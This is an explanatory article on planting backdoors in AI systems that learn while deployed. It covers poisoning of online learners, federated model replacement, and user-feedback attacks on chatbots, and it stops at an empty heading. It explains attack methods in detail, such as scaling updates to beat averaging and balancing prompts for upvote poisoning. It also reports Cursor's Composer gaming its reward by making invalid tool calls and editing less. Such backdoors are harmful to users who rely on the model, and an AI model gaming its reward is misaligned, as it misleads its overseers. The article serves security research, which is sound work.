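# Backdoors planted in AI systems while they are running

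## What is a backdoor, and what changes when the model is still learning?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an AI system behave as an attacker chose whenever a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. The system's other behaviour is almost unchanged. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. The payload is the behaviour that the trigger sets off, such as a wrong label from an image classifier or insecure code from a programming assistant.

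Most early research assumed that the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process before the system goes into use, so the victim receives a model that already contains the backdoor. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor in a system that is already running. Some systems keep changing after release, because they retrain on what their users do or write notes and procedures for themselves to consult later. And any model in use, whether or not it is still learning, is stored in computer memory as a long list of numbers that somebody might alter.

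### The definition and its two measures

Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input and y for the right answer to it. Let x + d stand for the same input with the trigger d added, and let t be the answer the attacker wants. A backdoored model then meets two conditions at once, for most inputs x:

f(x) = y, and f(x + d) = t, where t ≠ y.

The second condition is the attacker's goal. The first keeps the backdoor hidden, because the model gives the right answers when anyone tests it on ordinary inputs.

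The definition comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a model. The customer accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-back test data reaches a threshold. To plant a backdoor, the company must deliver a model that reaches the threshold but answers differently from an honestly trained model on every input with some secret property. Under this definition, the property can be anything that divides inputs into two groups, so a trigger need not be a visible mark.

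In their best-known experiment, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. They used a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and added copies of stop signs with the square to its training data, labelled as speed limits. After training, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

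This works easily because training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label, and in the doctored examples the yellow square predicts "speed limit" perfectly. When Gu and colleagues looked inside the traffic-sign networks, they found groups of neurons near the output that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. The network had in effect learned a small, separate detector for the trigger, which partly explains why its ordinary performance barely suffered.

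Researchers describe a backdoor with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the system handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. Suppose a spam filter sorts 970 of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly before an attack and 968 afterwards. Its clean accuracy has fallen from 97.0% to 96.8%, a change that would be hard to notice. If testers then add the trigger phrase to 200 spam messages and the filter lets 190 through, the attack success rate is 95%. The test uses only spam because the filter would normally let legitimate messages through.

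Neither number means much alone. A spam filter that lets every message through has a perfect attack success rate but is useless. The results on triggered inputs also need to be compared with those of an untampered model, because a trigger can cause errors without any backdoor. In a variant of the traffic-sign experiment, where the payload was any wrong label, the yellow square alone cut the untampered network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy on the same marked signs was 1.3%. The comparison shows that the backdoor caused most of the errors. Real spam filters have given results close to the invented ones above. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) reports attack success rates of 100% and 99.36% for two triggers, with results on clean mail very similar to those of untampered filters.

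### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. It is easy to confuse with a backdoor trigger, since either can be a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker who makes an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged and must search for a pattern that fools it. Planting a backdoor changes the model, which lets the attacker choose any pattern as the trigger, including one that looks innocent. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because responding differently to a particular property of the input is part of what neural networks are meant to do.

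Prompt injection exploits the way applications join untrusted text to trusted instructions. An assistant that reads a web page may treat a sentence on that page as an order. Normally the sentence affects the model only while it is in the text being processed, and nothing of it remains in the weights or in storage after the session ends. But if an agent (a program that uses a model to take actions towards a goal) can save what it reads, an injected sentence may stay in its memory after the session ends and can then act as a backdoor.

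Some data poisoning aims to make a model worse at everything. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this availability poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They note that standard performance metrics usually reveal it because accuracy falls so far. A backdoor leaves those metrics nearly unchanged, but it takes the attacker more work. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data, because the attacker has to get the rule into the model and later get the trigger into an input.

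### What an update does

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. The small network that Gu and colleagues used to classify handwritten digits has about 280,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes they list, while large language models have billions.

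To train the network, an algorithm runs examples through it and computes the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the network's answers and the desired ones. The gradient of the loss indicates, for every weight, which way and how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A gradient update moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient of the loss)

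The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. The same update rule applies to legitimate and planted examples, so both contribute to the loss and change the weights in proportion to their contribution.

Fine-tuning continues training a model by the same procedure after its main training has finished, using new data and usually a small learning rate. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. An operator can test a checkpoint or put it into service. If a newer checkpoint goes wrong, the operator can return to an older one, which is the simplest form of rollback.

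Operators keep updating deployed models because real-world data drifts away from the training data. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, imitated such drift by rotating images of handwritten digits by a further four degrees in each of 15 rounds. Without updates, a classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 46%. They treat a deployed system as a sequence of models, each of which depends on the data seen so far and on the models before it. An attacker can therefore poison the data for the initial model, which is the classic attack, or the data for a later update while the system is in service, which is online poisoning.

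### A live learning loop in production

In a live learning system that updates its weights, the operator runs a cycle of six steps: serve a checkpoint to users, observe what they do with its output, turn the observations into a training signal, update the weights, test the new checkpoint, and release it. The cycle then starts again with the new checkpoint.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published fairly detailed accounts of two such loops. The older one trains Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day when *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) described it. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a numerical reward makes the model's actions more or less likely in future.

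Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion when it puts the chance of acceptance above 25%, and otherwise stays silent. The update follows from a result known as the policy gradient theorem:

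gradient of expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

Each suggestion that earned a positive reward changes the weights to make that suggestion more likely in that situation, and each one that earned a negative reward changes them to make it less likely. The reward depends on whether somebody pressed a key, so an outsider can influence the weights by choosing whether to press it. This is why poisoning through user feedback is worth taking seriously.

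The estimate is only sound if the suggestions came from the same model that the operator is updating. Once the weights change, the old observations are out of date, and Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users to collect fresh ones. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and gathering the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The training method therefore gives operators a reason to release often, which shortens the delay between what a user does and how the model behaves for everybody else.

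Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, the model that carries out longer programming tasks in Cursor's editor. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, distils them into reward signals, and uses these to update all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through evaluation suites to look for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

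The amount of data affects security. Jackson and colleagues write that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches before progress shows, which suggests that one person's feedback usually has little effect. They were also exploring versions of Composer specialised for particular organisations. With fewer people giving feedback, each would presumably have more influence.

Jain called Cursor's practice unusual, and said that most other language model providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

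Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward function.

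The model developed both exploits during training, without an attacker's involvement. This is usually called reward hacking, and it does not come only from live feedback. Cursor later reported that training Composer 2.5 on large numbers of synthetic tasks had produced more of it. The company found those cases with automated monitoring tools, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The two exploits are only indirectly relevant to backdoors. They show that a small decision about which observations to keep, or how to score them, can teach a deployed model something its makers did not intend, but they are not evidence that an outsider could find such a gap and use it on purpose. The editing exploit also changed Composer's behaviour broadly enough to be visible in a chart of editing rates, which a backdoor waiting for a rare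 trigger would not do.

### What an attacker can change in a running system

There are three targets: what the system learns from, what it stores outside its weights, and the weights themselves while they sit in memory.

The system's training data includes the inputs it collects, the feedback it turns into rewards, and any outside data used in an update. An attacker who uses this route supplies some of that data and relies on the operator's own training process to write the backdoor into the weights, without ever altering the model directly. This may require only an ordinary account, although how much an attacker can achieve with one is an empirical question.

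Material outside the weights includes an agent's saved memories, the documents it looks up, and the skills it writes for itself, which are stored instructions or code for tasks it expects to do again. A backdoor in this material can leave the weights unchanged, because the hidden rule is stored in a text or file and takes effect when the agent retrieves it.

An attacker can bypass learning by changing some of the model's weights in memory while it is in use. This requires some way to reach the machine running the model. Because the attack adds no poisoned examples to the training data, checking that data will not detect it.

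Vassilev and colleagues list attacker capabilities that correspond roughly to these targets: control of training data, of external resources that a model uses when it runs, and of the model's parameters. But their taxonomy, like most of the field, separates a training stage from a deployment stage, and in a live learning system the two overlap. A message to Composer is an input to a deployed model when the user sends it, and may be training data a few hours later. Vassilev and colleagues also mention an industrial example. Plants that use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems often retrain the detector on data collected during operation, because the normal readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, so that the detector later fails to notice a real attack.

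An attacker who targets a running system can watch it and adapt, unlike someone who poisons a model before its release. Someone who poisons a dataset months before training may not know the architecture, the other data or the training settings, and learns whether the attack worked only when the product appears. With a running system, the attacker can try the trigger on the current version and use the result to adjust the next attempt. If the operator releases a checkpoint every five hours, the attacker could make several attempts in a day. They can also wait to attack until they know who uses the system and for what.

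An attacker who targets a live system gives up control over later updates. Gu and colleagues imagined a malicious training company that could alter every part of the training procedure, or even set the weights by hand, and then deliver a model that would not change afterward. An attacker on a live system typically controls a small part of one update, which the operator may reject in testing. If the operator releases it, later updates will be built mostly from other people's data. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on fresh clean data gradually erases a backdoor. An attacker can make the backdoor last longer by continuing to poison updates, but must stay active and undetected to do so.

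## How much of what the model learns from must an attacker control?

Researchers can measure an attacker's contribution to a live system's training data as a count (say, 250 poisoned examples) or as a fraction (say, 0.1% of all examples). A service with a billion interactions is harder to poison than a small one only if an attack's success depends on the fraction rather than the count, because each additional honest user then dilutes the attacker's examples.

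Researchers have found evidence for both. Which one applies depends mainly on whether the clean examples work against the change the attacker wants, and on how quickly the model forgets what it has learned.

### Choosing where in the stream to attack

Training on a fixed dataset usually shuffles the examples, so an attacker cannot plan around their order. In online learning, the examples arrive one after another, and each changes the model before the next arrives. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) divides the problem into two settings. In the semi-online setting, people use only the final model. In the fully online setting, people use the model throughout, so the attacker cares about every intermediate version. Cursor's loops are closer to the fully online setting.

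Let w_t be the model's weights after t updates, T the length of the stream, and F(w) a score for how well the weights w serve the attacker's purpose. The attacker's problem is then:

semi-online: maximise F(w_T)

fully online: maximise F(w_1) + F(w_2) + … + F(w_T)

The attacker may alter at most K examples in the stream, and each set of weights must come from the previous set through an ordinary gradient update.

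This problem is harder to solve than its equivalent for a fixed dataset, because an altered example affects the weights at every later update. To find its effect on the final model, Wang and Chaudhuri multiply its immediate effect by a series of factors, one for each later update. In the logistic regression they studied, these factors tend to shrink the effect of older examples, partly because of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. But many learners also reduce their learning rate over time, which gives early examples more initial influence.

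The best place to attack depends on which of these effects is stronger. Wang and Chaudhuri tested attacks on four datasets, including one of spam and two of images. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, their attacks on the final model altered examples near the end of the stream. When it fell quickly, the attacks concentrated on the start. In the fully online setting, they also mostly altered early examples, since early damage carries over into many later models. The most effective strategy overall in that setting was to alter a block of examples at the beginning and then one example at regular intervals to reinforce the effect. That pattern would also suit someone trying to maintain a backdoor in a system that keeps learning, although the attacks in these experiments were only designed to lower accuracy.

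Wang and Chaudhuri found that the semi-online setting is easier to attack and that quickly falling learning rates are more dangerous. They suspect that both results arise because the model depends heavily on a small number of examples. They suggest averaging the weights over many recent updates as a possible defence, but did not test it. Their attacker has the large advantage of knowing the entire stream in advance, as well as the training algorithm and any defences.

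### Attacking without knowing the future

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows what is coming. They treat poisoning as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a changing system at the lowest total cost. At each step the attacker sees the model's current weights and the next example, and may replace that example with another. The learner then makes its usual update. The attacker pays a cost at every step:

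cost = λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change to the example)

The number λ is the weight the attacker gives to reaching the goal relative to the effort or risk of making large changes. An attacker planting a backdoor would measure the distance from the goal by the model's loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's chosen label, which is low when the backdoor works. The attacker tries to minimise the weighted sum of this distance and the effort or risk over time, counting later steps somewhat less.

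Nobody can calculate that sum exactly without knowing which examples will arrive, but the attacker can collect past examples and assume that future ones will be similar. Zhang and colleagues use model predictive control, a technique common in the car and aerospace industries. The attacker simulates a run of future examples, works out the best series of changes, makes only the first, and plans again once the next real example is known.

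The first test used a toy learner that tracks the centres of two clusters of points on a line. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner started from −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push it further away, to −3 and +3. With no attack, the total cost over 500 steps was 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the immediate cost, reduced it to 3,372. The planning attacker reduced it to 1,265, almost matching the 1,256 of a hypothetical attacker who knew the whole stream. The planning attacker made large, high-cost changes early on, and later needed only small ones to hold the model in place.

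The results on real data were similar. In all ten tasks that Zhang and colleagues ran, greedy attacks were only slightly better than no attack. In the seven tasks where the planner could look 80 steps ahead, it performed as well as the attacker who knew the coming data. In these experiments, anticipating how the model would respond to poisoning helped the attacker much more than knowing what data would come next.

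Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attacker who has to estimate the distribution of the data loses at most an amount proportional to the error in the estimate. This guarantee is weak in practice because, at the discount rate used in their experiments, the limit is below the largest possible loss only if the estimate is within about 1% of the true distribution. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. In those experiments, however, the learners were small, the attacker could alter every example in the stream, and the goal was to push the weights towards a chosen target. Zhang and colleagues list backdoors as a possible goal but did not test one.

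### A threshold in the strength of the attack

An attacker who steers a model gradually may see no effect for a long time and then a sudden one. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, in *Attacks on Online Learners*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference of 2023, explain why with a simplified model called a teacher-student setup. The teacher is a fixed function that supplies the correct labels. The student is the learner, which has the same form as the teacher and tries to match it. The attacker stands between them and changes the labels:

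label the student sees = (1 − a) × correct label + a × attacker's label

With a = 0 the label is correct, and with a = 1 the attacker has replaced it completely. The attacker again balances progress towards a goal against the cost of making changes. A number C sets that cost, so a low C means a strong attack. For a linear student that trains on very large batches, Margiotta and colleagues solve the problem exactly. The student settles at a point between the teacher's weights and the attacker's target weights, having moved this fraction of the way to the target:

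d = 1 / (1 + C)

As C falls past 1, the student's weights change smoothly, but its accuracy can drop abruptly from 100% to zero. Suppose the attacker wants every label reversed, so the target weights are the teacher's multiplied by −1. The student's weights are then the teacher's multiplied by 1 − 2d. At C = 1.1 this multiplier is about 0.048. The weights are tiny but have the right sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign still gets every answer right. At C = 0.9 the multiplier is about −0.053, and the classifier gets every answer wrong.

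With smaller batches, random variation makes the fall less abrupt. Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar collapse in image classifiers, including two larger networks in which they retrained only the last layer to tell cats from dogs. A backdoor probably has a threshold too, since a classifier outputs the attacker's label only once that label's score exceeds the others. An attacker could be most of the way to that threshold while tests with the trigger still showed little effect.

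Batch size made a difference in this analysis. If the attacker applies the same value of a to a whole batch of P examples and plans one step ahead, the fraction becomes:

d = 1 / (1 + C × P/(P + 2))

For C = 1, this gives 0.75 with one example per batch, 0.55 with ten, and close to 0.5 with very many. Large batches help the learner because the attacker has to find a single change that suits many different examples. This advantage disappears if the attacker can choose a different change for each example, so an operator cannot count on large batches for protection against someone who writes every poisoned example individually.

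Margiotta and colleagues found that these one-step attacks were almost as good as attacks with full knowledge of the future, whereas Zhang and colleagues found greedy attacks nearly useless. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the attacks differ. The greedy attacker in the 2023 analysis looks only one update ahead but gives that update a large weight, tuned beforehand on simulated streams, to approximate long-run effects. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker has no such adjustment. The attacks also alter different parts of the data, labels in one paper and input features in the other.

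When the attacker controls only a fraction ρ of each batch, the analysis finds that C becomes C/ρ for large batches. With 1% of the examples, C is 100 times as large as with all of them. The analysis also implies a stricter limit if the attacker cannot exaggerate a label beyond its target value (a is at most 1). The student can then move at most a fraction ρ of the way to the target, so reversing the classifier would require control of more than half of the data.

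The fraction matters here because the clean examples pair the same kinds of input with the correct labels, so training on them counteracts the changes that the poisoned examples make to the weights. A backdoor largely avoids this conflict because clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger.

### A worked example: count or fraction?

In an invented example, a logistic model chooses between two labels by adding up a score s and converting it into a probability with the function sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One of its features, with weight w, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and is always 0 in clean data. We assume that on inputs with the trigger, the other features always contribute −3 to the score, so the probability of the attacker's label is sigmoid(w − 3). Before the attack, w is 0 and this probability is about 5%.

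The learning rate is 0.1. Each poisoned example contains the trigger and carries the attacker's label, and changes w as follows:

new w = old w + 0.1 × (1 − sigmoid(old w − 3))

The first poisoned example adds about 0.095 to w. Each further example adds less, because the model already gives the attacker's label a higher probability. After about 123 poisoned examples, w reaches 5 and an example adds only about 0.012. A triggered input then has an 88% chance of receiving the attacker's label.

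Clean examples don't change w, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its feature, and the trigger feature is 0 in every clean example. The poison makes up about 1.2% of the data if the model trains on 10,000 clean examples during the attack, and about 0.001% if it trains on 10 million. The backdoor is equally strong in both cases, so only the number of poisoned examples matters.

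Now add weight decay of 0.0001. Every update, including those on clean examples, multiplies w by 0.99999. This is a tiny reduction, but clean examples can cause it millions of times. If a steady fraction f of the examples is poisoned, w rises until decay cancels the push from the poison:

w = (f / 0.0001) × (1 − sigmoid(w − 3))

| Poisoned fraction | Poisoned examples per 100,000 updates | w settles near | Chance of the attacker's label |
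|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 5.2 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5.8 | 94% |

With weight decay, the attack's success depends on the fraction of the data the attacker supplies. An attacker who supplies 0.01% achieves little, however long the attack goes on. Once the poisoning stops, w halves in about 69,000 updates. If w starts at 5, the attacker's label stops being the more likely one after about 51,000 updates.

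The second column of the table shows how the two views are compatible. Decay alone would shrink w to about 37% of its value over 100,000 updates, so the effect of a poisoned example lasts roughly that long. The fraction of examples that are poisoned determines how many arrive within that period. If the attacker delivers 123 poisoned examples in a row, decay has almost no effect and only the count matters. If the attacker spreads them over ten million updates, the effect of nearly all the early ones has decayed before the last arrives.

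In a real neural network, the backdoor shares weights with ordinary behaviour, and no weight is reserved for the trigger. Training on clean examples changes those shared weights, so it can erase a backdoor even without weight decay, as it did when Li and colleagues fine-tuned on fresh clean data. How long a backdoor lasts therefore has to be measured, and may differ from one backdoor to another.

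### Evidence from training before release

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. At random places in each model's text, they hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

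The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered the backdoor to be working if perplexity increased by 50 after the trigger, and the increases at the end of training were above 200.

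A larger model sees more clean text than a smaller one, but it may also learn more from each example. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack success rate. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

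In another experiment, Souly and colleagues varied how the poison was distributed as they resumed the training of a partly trained 6.9-billion-weight model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar attack success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. But when a large part of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that putting the poison in only a few batches wastes some of it. If so, an attacker on a live system would do better to spread the poison over several updates than to put it all into one.

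The worked example predicts these results for a model with a long memory. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so training on it does not teach the model to ignore the phrase, and the training runs ended before forgetting could remove the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone, the attack success rate did fall slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

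None of these experiments involved a live system, where there are reasons to expect the fraction of the data the attacker controls to matter more. A live system keeps learning, so the attacker needs enough poisoned examples within the model's memory at any given time. The operator may also train on only a sample of what users send. If a backdoor needs 250 examples in the training data and the operator keeps one interaction in 1,000, the attacker has to submit about 250,000. If the operator collects a fixed amount of data for each update, the attacker has to submit twice as much when there are twice as many honest users. Souly and colleagues poisoned documents and model answers, but much of the signal in a live system comes from user feedback, which may scale differently.

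### Damage that waits for a later batch

Most online poisoning attacks do their damage gradually, which gives the operator a chance to notice and stop the training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that first prepares the model without visibly harming it, then causes nearly all the damage in a single update.

The method exploits a simple fact about gradient updates. Suppose the model makes a small update on a batch B. The loss on some other data V changes by approximately:

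change in loss on V = − learning rate × (gradient on V · gradient on B)

The dot product of two gradients is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. In a healthy model, gradients from different batches of ordinary data usually point in roughly the same direction, so their dot product is positive and learning from one batch also lowers the loss on the others.

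During what Pang and colleagues call the accumulative phase, the attacker alters training examples so that each update keeps the model accurate while moving the weights towards a region where the product for one particular later batch is strongly negative. The normal training step on that batch then makes the model much worse. Pang and colleagues call that batch the trigger batch, but it is training data, not a backdoor trigger.

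The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network first trained on clean images for 40 passes through the data, or 20,000 updates. The accumulative phase lasted another 1,000 updates and left accuracy at 82.09%. One update on a clean batch then cut accuracy to 27.66%. Without the accumulative phase, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

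The fraction again depends on which training examples are counted. The attacker altered every example during the accumulative phase, but these made up less than 5% of all the examples the network had trained on. Giving only the overall fraction would make the attack sound much easier to carry out than it was.

The headline result also depends on how far the attacker can go in each step. Pang and colleagues obtained it with the length of the gradients capped at 10. The same attack left accuracy at 69.54% with a cap of 1 and at 80.98% with a cap of 0.1, though tight caps also slow learning from clean data. When the attacker could make only small changes to the pixels of training images, the final batch lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points. In one version of that test, altering every image lowered accuracy by 12.0 points, and altering a tenth of the images in each batch lowered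 it by 6.2.

The attacker in these experiments has white-box access, meaning they can see the model's weights as they change. They must also be able to alter the incoming data and know the later batch well enough to prepare the model for it. Someone with an ordinary user account would have none of this. The result still matters for testing in a live learning loop, because a checkpoint can pass an accuracy test with its weights in a state where the next routine update will ruin it.

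Pang and colleagues distinguish their attack from a backdoor because it does its damage during training, affects the model's overall accuracy, and does not require tampering with inputs after training. They did not test whether similar preparation could make a model learn a backdoor unusually quickly.

### Federated learning and model replacement

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one shared model by contributing changes to the model instead of their data. In each round, a server sends out the current weights, and each participant trains the model on its own data and returns updated weights. The server then averages these, usually giving more influence to participants with more data.

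This arrangement gives an attacker two advantages over someone who can only submit examples. The server sends every participant the current weights, so taking part gives the attacker the white-box access that Pang and colleagues assume. And because the server never sees the training data, a participant can return any changes to the weights, including ones that no real example would have produced.

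Bagdasaryan and colleagues took advantage of this in an attack called model replacement, which they published in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Suppose n participants have equal influence, and let r be the server's learning rate. The server computes:

new weights = old weights + (r/n) × (sum of the participants' changes)

The attacker privately trains a backdoored copy of the model and calculates how it differs from the current one. The server will multiply this difference by r/n, so the attacker multiplies it by n/r before submitting it. The two factors cancel, and the whole difference ends up in the shared model.

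With n = 100 and r = 1, the factor is 100. Suppose the backdoor needs a certain weight to rise by 0.02. An unscaled submission would raise it by only 0.0002, so the attacker submits a change of 2, which the server's averaging reduces to 0.02. If the other 99 participants each submit a change of 0.0001 to the same weight, the final change is about 0.0201. The replacement is most accurate when the honest changes are small or cancel out, as they tend to when the model has nearly finished learning. With plain averaging and no limit on the size of a contribution, one participant in 100 can install a complete backdoor in one round, so the attacker's share of the participants is a poor measure of the danger.

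A norm limit caps the length of each participant's change. Suppose honest changes have a length of about 1, the backdoored model is also at a distance of 1 from the current model, and the server shortens any change longer than 1. The attacker's contribution then moves the shared model by at most 0.01 per round. Reaching the backdoored model would take at least 100 rounds, even if honest participants did nothing to undo the change. An attacker who controlled ten participants would need at least ten rounds. The limit turns model replacement into slower online poisoning, in which forgetting between rounds can undo some of the attacker's progress. It does not restrict the direction of a change, so a small malicious change still gets through.

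Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot dominate. One such rule, trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values proposed for each weight and averages the rest. Another, Krum, selects the one submission closest to the others. Either would normally reject a change 100 times the usual size. However, according to *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), Krum fails when many participants are malicious, and trimmed mean requires the server to guess how many are malicious.

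Shaaban and colleagues also attack such defences with malicious participants that work together. They send their changes to a coordinating server, which uses them to estimate what honest changes look like and adjusts the malicious ones to resemble them. The attackers know which averaging rule and defence the real server uses, so they can test the adjustments beforehand. In an experiment on handwritten digits, against a defence that examines each participant's history, the attack cut the shared model's accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. Shaaban and colleagues also propose a better detector and a way to repair the model afterwards.

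This was availability poisoning, not a backdoor, but the experiment undermines the assumption that malicious changes will look unusual. Once a server limits the size of contributions and discards outliers, a lone attacker can achieve much less in one round, and the difficulty of an attack depends more on how many participants the attacker can enrol. Enrolling them may be easy where anyone can join with a new device, and hard where the participants are a handful of hospitals or banks that know each other.

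## Can an ordinary user plant a backdoor with inputs and feedback alone?

Participants in federated learning send changes to the model's weights to a server. A chatbot user can only type messages and, in many products, rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They cannot see the weights or write the model's answers, and they don't know which conversations the operator will train on.

Experiments suggest that an ordinary user could change a model's answers on a chosen topic if the operator trains on user ratings with little filtering. There is much less evidence that a user can plant a secret trigger with only a rating button. The attackers who have done this could also edit the model's output, alter its training data, or get their own inputs processed alongside a victim's.

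### How a rating changes the weights

Preference tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that people liked and less likely to give answers that they disliked. One method that works with single upvotes and downvotes is KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The operator keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and computes a number r for each rated answer:

r = log(probability of the answer under the current model / its probability under the reference)

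When tuning begins, the two models are identical and r is 0. If tuning makes the answer more likely, r becomes positive. KTO then minimises this loss:

loss = average of [1 − sigmoid(f × β × (r − z))]

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, z measures how far the current model has drifted from the reference overall, and the constant β sets how quickly the loss levels off as r grows. Training reduces the loss by raising r for an upvoted answer, which makes the answer more likely, and by lowering r for a downvoted one. The sigmoid is steepest when its input is 0, so a rating has the most effect on an answer whose probability has not yet changed much during tuning.

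The user controls two parts of each training example, the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. An attacker who wants to upvote a falsehood therefore has to get the model to produce it first.

### Why the bad answer should appear about half the time

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give the attacker's answer or a normal one. The attacker upvotes the bad answer when it appears and downvotes the normal one.

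A simple case with two possible answers explains the need for balance. Let p be the probability of the bad answer, and suppose the model computes it as sigmoid(s) from a score s. An upvote raises s in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. But the attacker can only give that upvote when the bad answer appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. The average effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to:

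p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. An attacker whose prompt is at either of those extremes would need about 25 times as many attempts to get the same initial effect as at 50%. Downvotes on the normal answer follow the same formula, because the normal answer appears in a fraction 1 − p of attempts and each downvote has an effect proportional to p.

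Capable models are easy to balance because they follow unusual instructions closely. Hillel and colleagues got the unwanted answer 43% of the time from GPT-5 and about 47% from Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. Zephyr-7B-beta, the older open model used in their main experiments, gave it 68% of the time. They tested only this first step on GPT-5, since outsiders cannot run their own preference tuning on that model's live feedback.

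The rated examples contain the attacker's strange prompt, which other users will never type, so the attack only matters if the effect of training carries over to ordinary questions. One version of the attack therefore includes the ordinary question in the strange prompt. Training then makes the false answer more likely after text containing that question. Since the model uses the same weights for similar texts, some of that increase should remain when the question appears alone.

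### What the ratings changed

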